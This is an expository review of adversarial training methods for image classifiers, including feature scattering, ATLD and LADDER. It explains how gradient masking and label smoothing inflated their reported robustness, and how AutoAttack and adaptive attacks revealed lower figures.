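### The 2019 results and the ablations

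Zhang and Wang trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In the table, C&W means PGD with the score gap in place of the cross-entropy loss. The last four rows are ablations, each of which changes one component of feature scattering and keeps the other settings.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
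| PGD | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Bilateral | 91.2% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Same setup, random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Same setup, label-driven | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Same setup, each image matched to itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Same setup, all pairs weighted equally | 90.0% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

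Feature scattering was 25.6 percentage points more accurate than PGD training under 20-step PGD, and it was also more accurate on clean images. It also led on the other data sets, scoring 47.2% under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.6% for PGD training, and 62.9% on SVHN, compared with 47.9%.

The ablations test the claim about the boundary most directly, because they change only the perturbation. Taken at face value, they show that removing labels helps little. Replacing the label-driven perturbation with one that moves each image away from its own clean version raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 1.5 points, while switching from that to optimal transport added another 13. The benefit, if real, comes from how the method matches images within the batch.

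The rest of the setup also matters a great deal. With label-driven perturbations, it scored 56.0%, 11 points more than standard PGD training, despite taking one step per batch instead of seven. It also used label smoothing of 0.5, which softens the usual all-or-nothing labels, and ran for 200 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the PGD baseline. Even with random noise it scored 29.9%, while ordinary training scored zero. Either these settings make the network much more robust, or they make PGD a less reliable test of robustness.

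Changing the transport solver had a smaller effect. An alternative solver, IPOT, gave 69.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD instead of 70.5%, and 56.9% under 100-step C&W instead of 60.6%.

### Warning signs before publication

The reviewers of Zhang and Wang's paper had already suspected gradient masking. One pointed to the eight-point gap between PGD and C&W after 100 steps. The two attacks differ only in their loss and give similar results on most models, including the PGD-trained network in the table. Accuracy also kept falling as the number of attack steps increased. On SVHN, it fell from 62.9% after 20 steps to 52.0% after 100 for feature scattering, compared with a drop from 47.9% to 46.0% for PGD training.

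In the submitted version, adversarial images made on an undefended network reduced the model's accuracy to 59.7%, slightly below the 60.6% from the strongest attack on the model itself. This was even stranger, because attacks with full access to a model should do better than attacks made on another model. Zhang and Wang replied that they had entered results from the wrong experiment, and two of the three reviewers raised their scores.

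In the corrected table, the model correctly classified about 89% of adversarial images generated from the undefended network and 80% to 82% of those generated from a second feature-scattering model. Zhang and Wang took this as evidence that the network had learned a genuine defence. The test is weak, however, because attacks generated from an undefended model often fail against robust ones, and a second model trained the same way may mislead the attack in the same way.

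The reviewers also asked for attacks that use no gradients, a fairer use of restarts and a study of the label smoothing. They wanted an image to count as robust only if it survived every restart, whereas Zhang and Wang had averaged over all images in each run and then picked the worst run. One reviewer called smoothing of 0.5 very large for this kind of training and asked for standard PGD training with the same smoothing. Another noticed that in the paper's supplement, raising the smoothing to 0.8 increased accuracy under the strongest attack from about 60% to 65%.

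### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test any defence without tuning the attack to it. An image counts as robust only if it survives four attacks:

- **Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.** Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole allowed range, and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.
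- **Auto-PGD with a targeted score ratio.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn and tries to raise each one's score above that of the true class.
- **FAB.** Instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. For each target class, it treats the boundary as locally flat and steps toward it.
- **Square Attack.** It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

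The first three attacks take 100 steps per run. The ratio in the second one is a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss,

DLR = −(s_y − max s_j) / (s_(1) − s_(3)), with the maximum over j ≠ y,

where s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 3, 2 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −1/3. It stays at −1/3 if the model multiplies every score by ten, so a model cannot defeat this attack by rescaling its outputs. The cross-entropy loss lacks this protection, because a large enough scale makes its gradient round to zero.

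### The re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested Zhang and Wang's released CIFAR-10 model, along with several others whose published results had looked strong. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
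| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral, first model | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second model | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

Feature scattering lost 24 points of robust accuracy and fell 7.4 points below PGD training. It was still about three points more accurate on clean images (89.98% against 87.14%). The PGD-trained network is also slightly larger.

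Under the cross-entropy attack alone, the feature-scattering model would have kept an accuracy of 64.42%. Because of gradient masking, this attack failed to find adversarial versions that exist within the budget for more than a quarter of all test images. For the PGD-trained model, it missed fewer than 1% of the images.

Three other results in the re-evaluation support this diagnosis:

- Square Attack left feature scattering at 59.12%, so random search without any gradients found more errors than 100 steps along the cross-entropy gradient. On the PGD-trained model, the gradient attack was far stronger than random search.
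- Ordinary PGD worked better with crude steps. With steps of ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss, it left feature scattering at 67.38%, but with steps of 2ε it left only 57.31%. Croce and Hein liken such large steps to an informed random search. On the PGD-trained model, they made the attack slightly weaker.
- Aiming at specific classes helped far more than usual. With the score ratio, switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack lowered feature scattering's accuracy by 11.67 points, compared with 1.75 for PGD training.

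The re-evaluation refutes the model's claimed lead over PGD training, but the model is still much more robust than an ordinary one, which has a robust accuracy of zero.

### How label smoothing can mislead an attack

Under the usual definition, label smoothing of α takes a share α of the true class's probability and spreads it equally over all K classes. With α = 0.5 and ten classes, the target becomes 55% for the true class and 5% for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the true class's score exceeds every other score by log(0.55/0.05), or about 2.4. Larger gaps raise the loss.

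This affects the attack through the gradient formula given earlier, which weights each wrong class by its probability. If all nine wrong classes have a probability of 5%, the gradient is

∇L = −0.45 ∇s_y + 0.05 Σ ∇s_j, summed over the nine wrong classes.

If the ten score gradients are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the sum over the nine rivals has length 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, in units of one score gradient, compared with 0.45 for the true class's term. The attack then mostly pushes down the true class's score and does little to raise any particular rival's. A targeted attack gives equal weight to the true class's score and the target's, which may be why it does so much better.

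Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show how strong the effect of smoothing can be. They trained a wide residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images only, with smoothing of 0.9, and compared it with two adversarially trained networks:

| Attack, 8/255 | Label smoothing only | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
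| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| PGD from diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

The network without any adversarial training appeared the most robust of the three under 20-step PGD. It resisted 20 small steps better than 10 larger ones, the opposite of what a real defence would show. Attacks restarted from well-chosen points found an adversarial version of nearly every image. The apparent protection became substantial once smoothing exceeded 0.3, so Zhang and Wang's setting of 0.5 is in the range where PGD becomes unreliable.

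Fu and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional sketch. Smoothing compresses the scores into a narrow range, which shifts the points where the highest-scoring class changes. An attack that follows the slope of the true class's score can then end in a dip where that class still has the highest score. They found that scores ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.3 to 2.2 with smoothing of 0.5. The second range is 2.5 wide, close to the gap of 2.4 calculated above.

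#### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, examined feature scattering. They split the attack's objective, the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, into its two terms. An attack can raise the wrong-class score or lower the true-class score, but for many pixels these require opposite changes. If one term has much larger gradients, it determines the attack's direction, even when following the other term would cause an error.

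In the one-dimensional example, an input starts at 0 and the attack can move it by up to 2 in either direction. The true class's score falls steeply to the right, so an attack that follows the combined gradient moves the input to +2, where the prediction is still correct. The model makes its error at −2, which the attack would reach by following only the gradient of the wrong class's score.

To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs. They add up the gradient sizes separately for the pixels where the first term's gradient is larger and those where the second's is, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, models trained with feature scattering, bilateral training or adversarial interpolation had much higher ratios than models trained with ordinary or PGD training.

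They then ran 20-step PGD using each term separately. On the PGD-trained model, using only one term was less effective than using both, as expected. On the feature scattering model and the other imbalanced models, raising the wrong score alone fooled the network more often than the full objective did. The cross-entropy attack performed about as well as an attack that only lowers the true score, which fits the calculation with weights of 0.45 and 0.05.

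Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one of the major causes of the imbalance. The imbalance also appears with the plain score gap, where the two terms have equal weight, so some of it must come from the sizes of the gradients. Sensible adversarial training, which stops perturbing an image once the loss passes a threshold, showed it too. Croce and Hein measured a fall from 57.23% to 34.22% for this method.

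Smoothing cannot explain all of feature scattering's robustness. Fu and colleagues' network lost nearly all its robustness under better attacks, while Zhang and Wang's kept 36.64%. Most of what Zhang and Wang's network kept must have come from training on perturbed images.

### The possible role of one-step training

Training with a single step is another plausible cause, since Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large FGSM steps had no resistance to attacks with several steps. A network can lower its loss on one-step perturbations by moving the boundary away from the images, or by bending its scores near each image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless perturbation. An attack with more steps can correct its direction, which makes bending the scores less effective.

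The random start in feature scattering makes the perturbations less predictable, which should help. Findings about FGSM also may not carry over fully, because feature scattering follows the gradient of the transport cost. Separating the effect of using a single step from that of label smoothing would require training networks with and without smoothing, each with one step and with several, and testing them all with AutoAttack. The study the reviewers requested would have covered part of this comparison.

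### Adversarial interpolation and bilateral training

The other methods in the re-evaluation table are similar to feature scattering. Bilateral training perturbs both the image and the label. It shifts some probability from the true class to the others, which is label smoothing when all wrong classes get the same share. Adversarial interpolation also combines perturbed images with altered labels, according to Ma and colleagues.

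Their scores fell in the same way. AutoAttack reduced the score of adversarial interpolation from 68.7% to 36.45%, and that of the second bilateral model from 66.9% to 26.93%. Both models scored about 70% under the cross-entropy attack, close to the published figures, but less than 38% under the targeted attack.

These parallels make it unlikely that optimal transport alone caused the masking. Bilateral training does not use optimal transport, and its second model lost 40 points, compared with 24 for feature scattering. All three methods soften labels, which is consistent with the smoothing experiments.

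### The ablation under stronger attacks

Croce and Hein tested the released feature-scattering model but not the versions from the ablation. Ma and colleagues also used the released model, so neither evaluation shows whether optimal transport still beats label-driven perturbations when the attack doesn't depend on misleading gradients.

Gradient masking may have inflated the lead of the optimal transport version, which had the best scores. One warning sign of masking is a gap between accuracy under 100-step PGD and under 100-step C&W, and that gap was largest with optimal transport, at 8.0 points. It was 5.4 points with each image matched to itself, 4.2 with label-driven perturbations and 3.3 with equal weights. Optimal transport still led the label-driven version by 10.3 points under C&W, but testing with AutoAttack could confirm, shrink or reverse that lead.

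The comparison with standard PGD training cannot replace this test, because the two models differ in label smoothing, number of attack steps, length of training and network size, as well as in the perturbation. Feature scattering's lower score under AutoAttack shows that its full training setup is less robust, but not which of these differences is responsible.

### The RobustBench standings

Errors of this kind led Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues to set up RobustBench, a standard evaluation for published defences. In April 2026, among its 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, feature scattering ranked 88th, adversarial interpolation 89th, bilateral training 93rd and an ordinary network last.

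The leaders combine adversarial training with very large networks and huge numbers of synthetic images:

| Rank | Entry | Synthetic training images | Clean | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2 | *MeanSparse*, applied to the model ranked first | 300 million | 93.60% | 73.10% |
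| 4 | *Robust Principles* | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 5 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the list, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowered the score to 73.10%.

Data and network size explain part of the gap between these models and feature scattering, which used neither synthetic images nor a very large network. A fairer comparison is with the best network of the common WideResNet-34-10 design trained without extra or synthetic images. It reaches 58.04%, about 21 points more than feature scattering achieved with a slightly smaller network.

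Several methods that push images toward the boundary also rank higher. TRADES has 53.08%, friendly adversarial training 53.51%, and DyART 63.89% using 10 million synthetic images. For the leading entries, RobustBench lists the extra data and the architecture but not how the training perturbations were generated, so readers cannot tell from the ranking alone how strongly those perturbations push images toward the boundary.

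## Training against shifts in the latent distribution

Feature scattering compares each batch of images only with its own perturbed version. Qian and colleagues wanted perturbations that reflect the whole data set. Their method, adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), uses the distribution of latent features over all images. It perturbs images to make this distribution differ as much as possible from that of clean images, and trains the classifier to shrink the difference.

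Attacks appear to shift latent features. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives such a shift theoretically for summary statistics of the features. It is less clear that training against the shift produces a robust classifier. ATLD's best-known score, 70.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, comes from a model that also alters every input at test time. Later tests found robust accuracy of only 12.6% with such a step and 7.7% without it.

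### The three players

Let f(x) be the latent features of image x in the last layer before the softmax. Clean images produce a distribution Q of these features, and perturbed images produce a distribution P. ATLD minimises over the weights θ

average of L(f(x′), y) + Div(P*, Q),

where Div measures how far apart two distributions are, and P* is the distribution furthest from Q that perturbations within the budget can produce.

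Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for a deep network, so Qian and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator. This second network takes latent features and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they came from a perturbed image. If it does no better than chance, the two distributions are probably similar.

Training is then a game between the perturbations, the discriminator and the classifier. Each round has four steps:

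1. Pass the clean images through both networks and compute the gradient of log D with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises log D: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log D(f(x))).
3. Update the discriminator to separate clean features from perturbed ones.
4. Update the classifier to label the perturbed images correctly and to make the two sets of features harder to separate.

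TRADES and feature scattering need a random start because their gradients are zero at the clean image, but ATLD doesn't because the gradient of log D is usually nonzero there. ATLD also takes only a single step, which keeps training fairly fast. On the same graphics card, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 21.6 minutes with ATLD, 25.2 with feature scattering and 28.9 with seven-step PGD training.

### An error in the printed divergence

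The usual way to train a discriminator is to maximise the average of

log D(perturbed) + log(1 − D(clean)).

The best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and scores −1.39 when the two distributions are identical, and its score approaches 0 when they don't overlap. Adding 1.39 to the score and halving the result gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Qian and colleagues set out to estimate.

Their paper prints 1 − log D(clean) in place of log(1 − D(clean)), in both the main text and the appendix. If the discriminator outputs 0.99 for perturbed features and 0.01 for clean ones, the usual score is −0.02, close to its upper bound, but the printed score is 5.6. The printed score rises to 10.2 if the output for clean features falls to 0.0001. Because it has no upper bound, it cannot estimate a divergence that never exceeds 0.69.

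The appendix derivation doesn't lead to the printed expression either. It uses log D as the output activation and −log(2 − e^g) as the conjugate function. The objective subtracts the conjugate, so substituting log D for g gives a clean term of log(2 − D). The activation comes from the usual discriminator objective, but the conjugate comes from the Jensen–Shannon version. With the activation that matches this conjugate, log(2D), the sum becomes log(2D) + log(2 − 2D), which is the usual objective plus a constant.

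For a given discriminator, the error in the printed loss doesn't affect the perturbations, because the clean term stays constant while the attack changes x′. It would affect the discriminator's training, because the printed loss gives only a weak gradient for clean features that the discriminator confidently mistakes for perturbed ones, and continues to give a gradient for those it already gets right. The error may be only typographical. The README of the released code, *ATLD pytorch*, lists the training and testing commands but not the loss.

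Even the correct formula gives only a lower bound on the divergence. If the discriminator is poor, the classifier can lower the estimate while the distributions remain far apart.

### Which way the perturbations point

Perturbations computed without labels can still be biased toward the decision boundary, although Qian and colleagues argue that leaving out the labels guarantees they won't be. A small example shows how this bias can arise.

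Suppose there is one latent feature, z, with the decision boundary at z = 0. Clean features of two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −2 and +2. The best discriminator under the usual objective outputs the density of perturbed features divided by the total density of perturbed and clean ones. Its output therefore depends on where earlier perturbations moved the features:

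| Centres of earlier perturbed features | D at z = 0 | D at z = 1 | D at z = 2 | D at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 (moved inward) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| −3 and +3 (moved outward) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

If earlier perturbations moved the data toward the decision boundary, the discriminator's output D peaks there, and the next perturbation moves both classes toward it without using labels. If earlier perturbations moved the data away from the boundary, the next one does the same. The discriminator therefore reinforces the effect of earlier perturbations, while the classifier's updates counteract it.

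Outward perturbations would teach the classifier little, since they make images easier to classify. Qian and colleagues did not compare the perturbations' directions with the shortest route to the boundary, so it is unknown which case is closer to ATLD on photographs. Their direct evidence is the toy figure discussed earlier.

### Class labels in the discriminator

ATLD also uses labels indirectly. Latent features form a cluster for each class, and a discriminator can miss some of the clusters. Qian and colleagues therefore give the discriminator one output for D and one for each class, or 11 outputs for CIFAR-10. They train the class outputs on the true labels of both clean and perturbed images.

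The formula for an image's perturbation uses only the D output, not the image's own label. But class labels help determine the discriminator's weights and shape the latent features, which come from a classifier trained on labels. Qian and colleagues describe the class outputs as optional. Their ablation study doesn't include a version without those outputs, so it doesn't measure the labels' influence.

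Ignoring labels also limits what the divergence can guarantee. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues show in *One Stone, Two Birds* that, in theory, a smaller discrepancy between clean and adversarial distributions can help reduce the expected loss on adversarial examples. Such a result protects a classifier only if the comparison accounts for which features belong to which class. If perturbation gave every cat image a dog's features and every dog image a cat's, the pooled distribution would be unchanged but every prediction would be wrong. ATLD's D output compares pooled features, so the classification loss has to protect against this kind of swap.

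### Inference with Manifold Transformation

At test time, Qian and colleagues add a step called Inference with Manifold Transformation (IMT). It reverses the training perturbation by moving each pixel in the direction that lowers log D, which should make the discriminator classify the image as clean. The classifier then labels the altered image.

They report three versions of the model, all with the same trained weights. ATLD− omits IMT, ATLD applies it in full, and ATLD+ halves the step when D is between 0.3 and 0.7. These are the published results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

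| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 90.00% | 68.60% | 60.60% | 36.64% |
| ATLD− (no IMT) | 93.34% | 72.82% | 65.40% | – |
| ATLD (full IMT) | 86.42% | 74.20% | 75.20% | 70.49% |
| ATLD+ (limited IMT) | 90.78% | 74.53% | 74.46% | 70.60% |

On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack figures are 31.09% for ATLD and 32.36% for ATLD+. The paper acknowledges that ATLD− is vulnerable to AutoAttack but gives no figure for it.

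Without IMT, the model's accuracy under PGD and C&W differs by more than seven points, a warning sign that reviewers had also noticed in feature scattering. IMT closes the gap but lowers clean accuracy by almost seven points. On SVHN, the full version classifies 89.07% of FGSM images correctly but only 85.85% of unperturbed ones, so FGSM raises the model's accuracy instead of testing its robustness.

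According to the README, AutoAttack prints the accuracy for ATLD−, and a separate IMT script prints the accuracy for the full method, ATLD. This suggests that AutoAttack searched for errors in the classifier alone, and that IMT then altered the images AutoAttack had found.

### Why a test-time step needs its own attack

With IMT, the prediction depends on an altered version of the image the attacker submits, so an attack that doesn't account for the alteration optimizes its perturbation for the wrong image.

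Suppose a positive example sits at 0.05 on a line, and the classifier predicts positive above 0. The attacker can move the example by up to 0.08, and the defence then moves it by 0.16 in whichever direction lowers D. An attack on the classifier alone moves the example to −0.03. If D decreases to the right there, the defence moves it to 0.13, which corrects the prediction. But if D decreases to the left at 0.01, the defence would move an example from there to −0.15, causing an error that the classifier alone would not have made. An attack on the classifier alone would not select 0.01, because the classifier is correct there.

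AutoAttack is especially easy to misuse in this way. As Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, it returns the original image when it fails, and once it finds an error, it doesn't go on to increase the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. Many of the images it returns may therefore lie just past the boundary, where even a crude alteration can restore the correct prediction.

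Qian and colleagues did try adaptive attacks. They added the discriminator's loss to the attack's objective, or followed an attack on the classifier with one step against the discriminator. The table compares these with the ordinary C&W attack on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | ATLD− | ATLD | ATLD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps against the classifier | 67.63% | 79.81% | 79.31% |
| 20 steps against classifier and discriminator together | 70.21% | 79.38% | 79.49% |
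| 20 steps against the classifier, then one against the discriminator | 87.62% | 81.13% | 83.32% |

An adaptive attack should be stronger than the ordinary one, but the combined attack is at most half a point stronger on any version. On ATLD−, the extra discriminator step raises accuracy by 20 points, so it mostly undoes the attack. Fooling the discriminator is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of causing a wrong prediction after IMT.

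### The independent evaluation

Croce, Gowal and their co-workers attacked the full defence, using the released models and computing gradients through the IMT step. This is simple for a pure sign step, because the derivative of a sign function is zero wherever it exists. The attacker can therefore compute the classifier's gradient at the altered image and apply it to the submitted one. The researchers used Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and targeted score-ratio losses, and raised the number of restarts to 100 because they suspected gradient masking.

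| Model | Published robust accuracy | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| ATLD− | 65.40% | 7.7% |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% |

The first published figure is for 100-step C&W. The second matches the lowest ATLD+ score in Qian and colleagues' tests with attacks transferred from other models. That score came from C&W attacks on a PGD-trained network. C&W attacks on ATLD's own network should have transferred better, because ATLD+ uses the same weights, but ATLD+ still scored 79.77% against them. The network's gradients were evidently unreliable for finding inputs that it misclassifies.

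The evaluation also found that the released version of IMT moves pixels by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's budget, although the formula in the paper allows only ε. Even with this larger budget, IMT added just 4.9 points. Inference took about four times as long with IMT in these tests, whereas Qian and colleagues had measured no difference in running time.

AID-purifier, another defence in the study, closely resembles IMT in that it trains a discriminator to recognise perturbed images and alters inputs to lower the discriminator's output. On a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% under attacks computed on the classifier alone. Under attacks on the full defence, robust accuracy was 43.8%, lower than without the purifier. None of the five defences in the study that started from a robust network made that network more robust. RobustBench excludes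 models that optimise during inference, partly because its standard attack is unreliable for them.

### The contribution of the perturbations alone

ATLD−'s 7.7% is the relevant figure for the training method, and the full AutoAttack could only lower it. Croce and Hein measured 36.64% for feature scattering and 44.04% for PGD training. An ordinary network scores zero, so ATLD's training provides some robustness, but much less than the methods it was supposed to improve on.

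The comparison with feature scattering is more informative because the two methods have more in common. ATLD's code builds on feature scattering's, and both use wide residual networks, one-step perturbations, a budget of 8/255 and label smoothing of 0.5, so these settings can't explain the 29-point difference. The main differences are how the perturbations are chosen, the discriminator's part in the classifier's loss, and the length of training. ATLD trained for 400 passes through the data and feature scattering for 200, and the longer training could have added some robust overfitting.

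ATLD− has a clean accuracy of 93.34%, only about two points below ordinary training, as would be expected if its perturbed examples were seldom hard to classify. Qian and colleagues suggest that methods based on the global distribution may miss local perturbations that AutoAttack finds but PGD doesn't, which is compatible with gradient masking.

ATLD's apparent advantage over training that pushes images toward the boundary disappears under suitable attacks, so ATLD is not evidence against such training. This does not show that pushing images toward the boundary is better in general.

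### Diverse perturbations

In *Perturbation diversity certificates robust generalization* (2024), Qian, Zhang and colleagues later proved that promoting diversity among the perturbations can lead to a better bound on robust generalisation, the extent to which robustness on training images carries over to new ones. They also reported better results than PGD training and feature scattering on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under attacks such as PGD and C&W. Those attacks also made feature scattering and ATLD look much more robust than they were, so the reported lead needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

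At first sight, the theorem conflicts with Tian and Mao's, in which more dispersed perturbations give a worse bound. But dispersion, in their sense, compares perturbations of the same image from different starting points, and perturbations can also vary from one image to another. Suppose an attack can move each of two pixels by 1:

| Where the attack moves the images | Variation for one image | Variation between images |
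|---|---|---|
| Every image to the same corner | none | none |
| Each image to its own fixed corner | none | high |
| Each image to a random corner | high | high |

In the second row, the perturbations are diverse across the data set, yet each has zero dispersion. Training could therefore benefit from variety between images and suffer from unpredictability within each one. The two theorems could also both hold for the simpler reason that each concerns an upper limit on the generalisation gap, and lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

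Variety between images should also reduce label leaking, which is at its worst when every image in a class receives the same perturbation.

The ATLD paper cites earlier work by several of the same researchers, which attributes poor robust generalisation to latent features that are widely dispersed across perturbed training and test images. Diverse pixel changes don't have to cause this dispersion, because a classifier could map varied perturbations of an image to similar features.

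### LADDER: crossing the boundary on purpose

In *LADDER*, Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022) also worry that standard adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but they address this by aiming perturbations at the decision boundary in latent space. They argue that examples near the boundary are the most useful for placing it well.

Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network and collect the latent features that enter its last layer.
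2. Fit a linear support vector machine to these features. It separates two classes with a flat boundary, whose normal d is the direction perpendicular to it.
3. Move each image's features to z′ = z + ε·β·d, where β holds learned weights that emphasise some features over others, and turn z′ back into an image with a generator network.
4. Retrain the network on the original and generated images, usually with equal weight, keeping the original labels.

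The budget ε applies to the latent features, so the pixels can change much more than in PGD training. When ε is large, a handwritten 2 gradually becomes a 3. Some of the images in between are ambiguous even to people, and their original labels are debatable.

The table shows accuracy on clean test images. In the last column, a random direction replaces the boundary normal, and everything else stays the same. CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the network sorts into smiling and not smiling.

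| Data | Ordinary training | PGD training | LADDER | LADDER, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.13% | 90.79% | 99.12% | 98.99% |
| SVHN | 93.85% | 87.75% | 91.71% | 90.12% |
| CelebA | 91.40% | 89.55% | 91.95% | 91.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.99% | 79.12% | 85.92% | – |

LADDER beats PGD training on all four data sets, but the PGD baseline is weak. The baseline scored 79.12% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, whereas *Robust Alignment* reports 82.92% for standard adversarial training with the same kind of network. The random-direction column is a better test of the boundary's role. Moving examples along the boundary's normal in latent space gave clean accuracy 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than moving them in random directions, so moving them toward the boundary did less harm.

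The robustness results are much less favourable. Zhou and colleagues mainly tested attacks made without access to the trained model, and these were often too weak to be informative. For example, the ordinary MNIST network kept 99.56% accuracy under what the paper lists as AutoAttack. With full access to the MNIST models, PGD reduced LADDER's accuracy to 9.02% and that of a network trained on FGSM examples to 76.28%. The random-direction version scored 8.52%, so the boundary normal made almost no difference to robustness here.

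LADDER does protect against latent perturbations, the kind it trains on. Under latent attacks on SVHN, the LADDER network had 74.04% accuracy, compared with 42.48% for the ordinary network and 39.12% for the PGD-trained one. Stutz and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues found the same division between latent and pixel robustness with other generators. LADDER's high clean accuracy may therefore reflect a different and easier task, since its training images don't cover most pixel perturbations within the usual budget.

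Zhou and colleagues also combined LADDER with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 74.32% with TRADES alone to 80.70%, and accuracy under transferred PGD attacks from 73.89% to 77.04%. Latent examples moved toward the decision boundary can thus complement pixel perturbations, at least against attackers who can't see the model.
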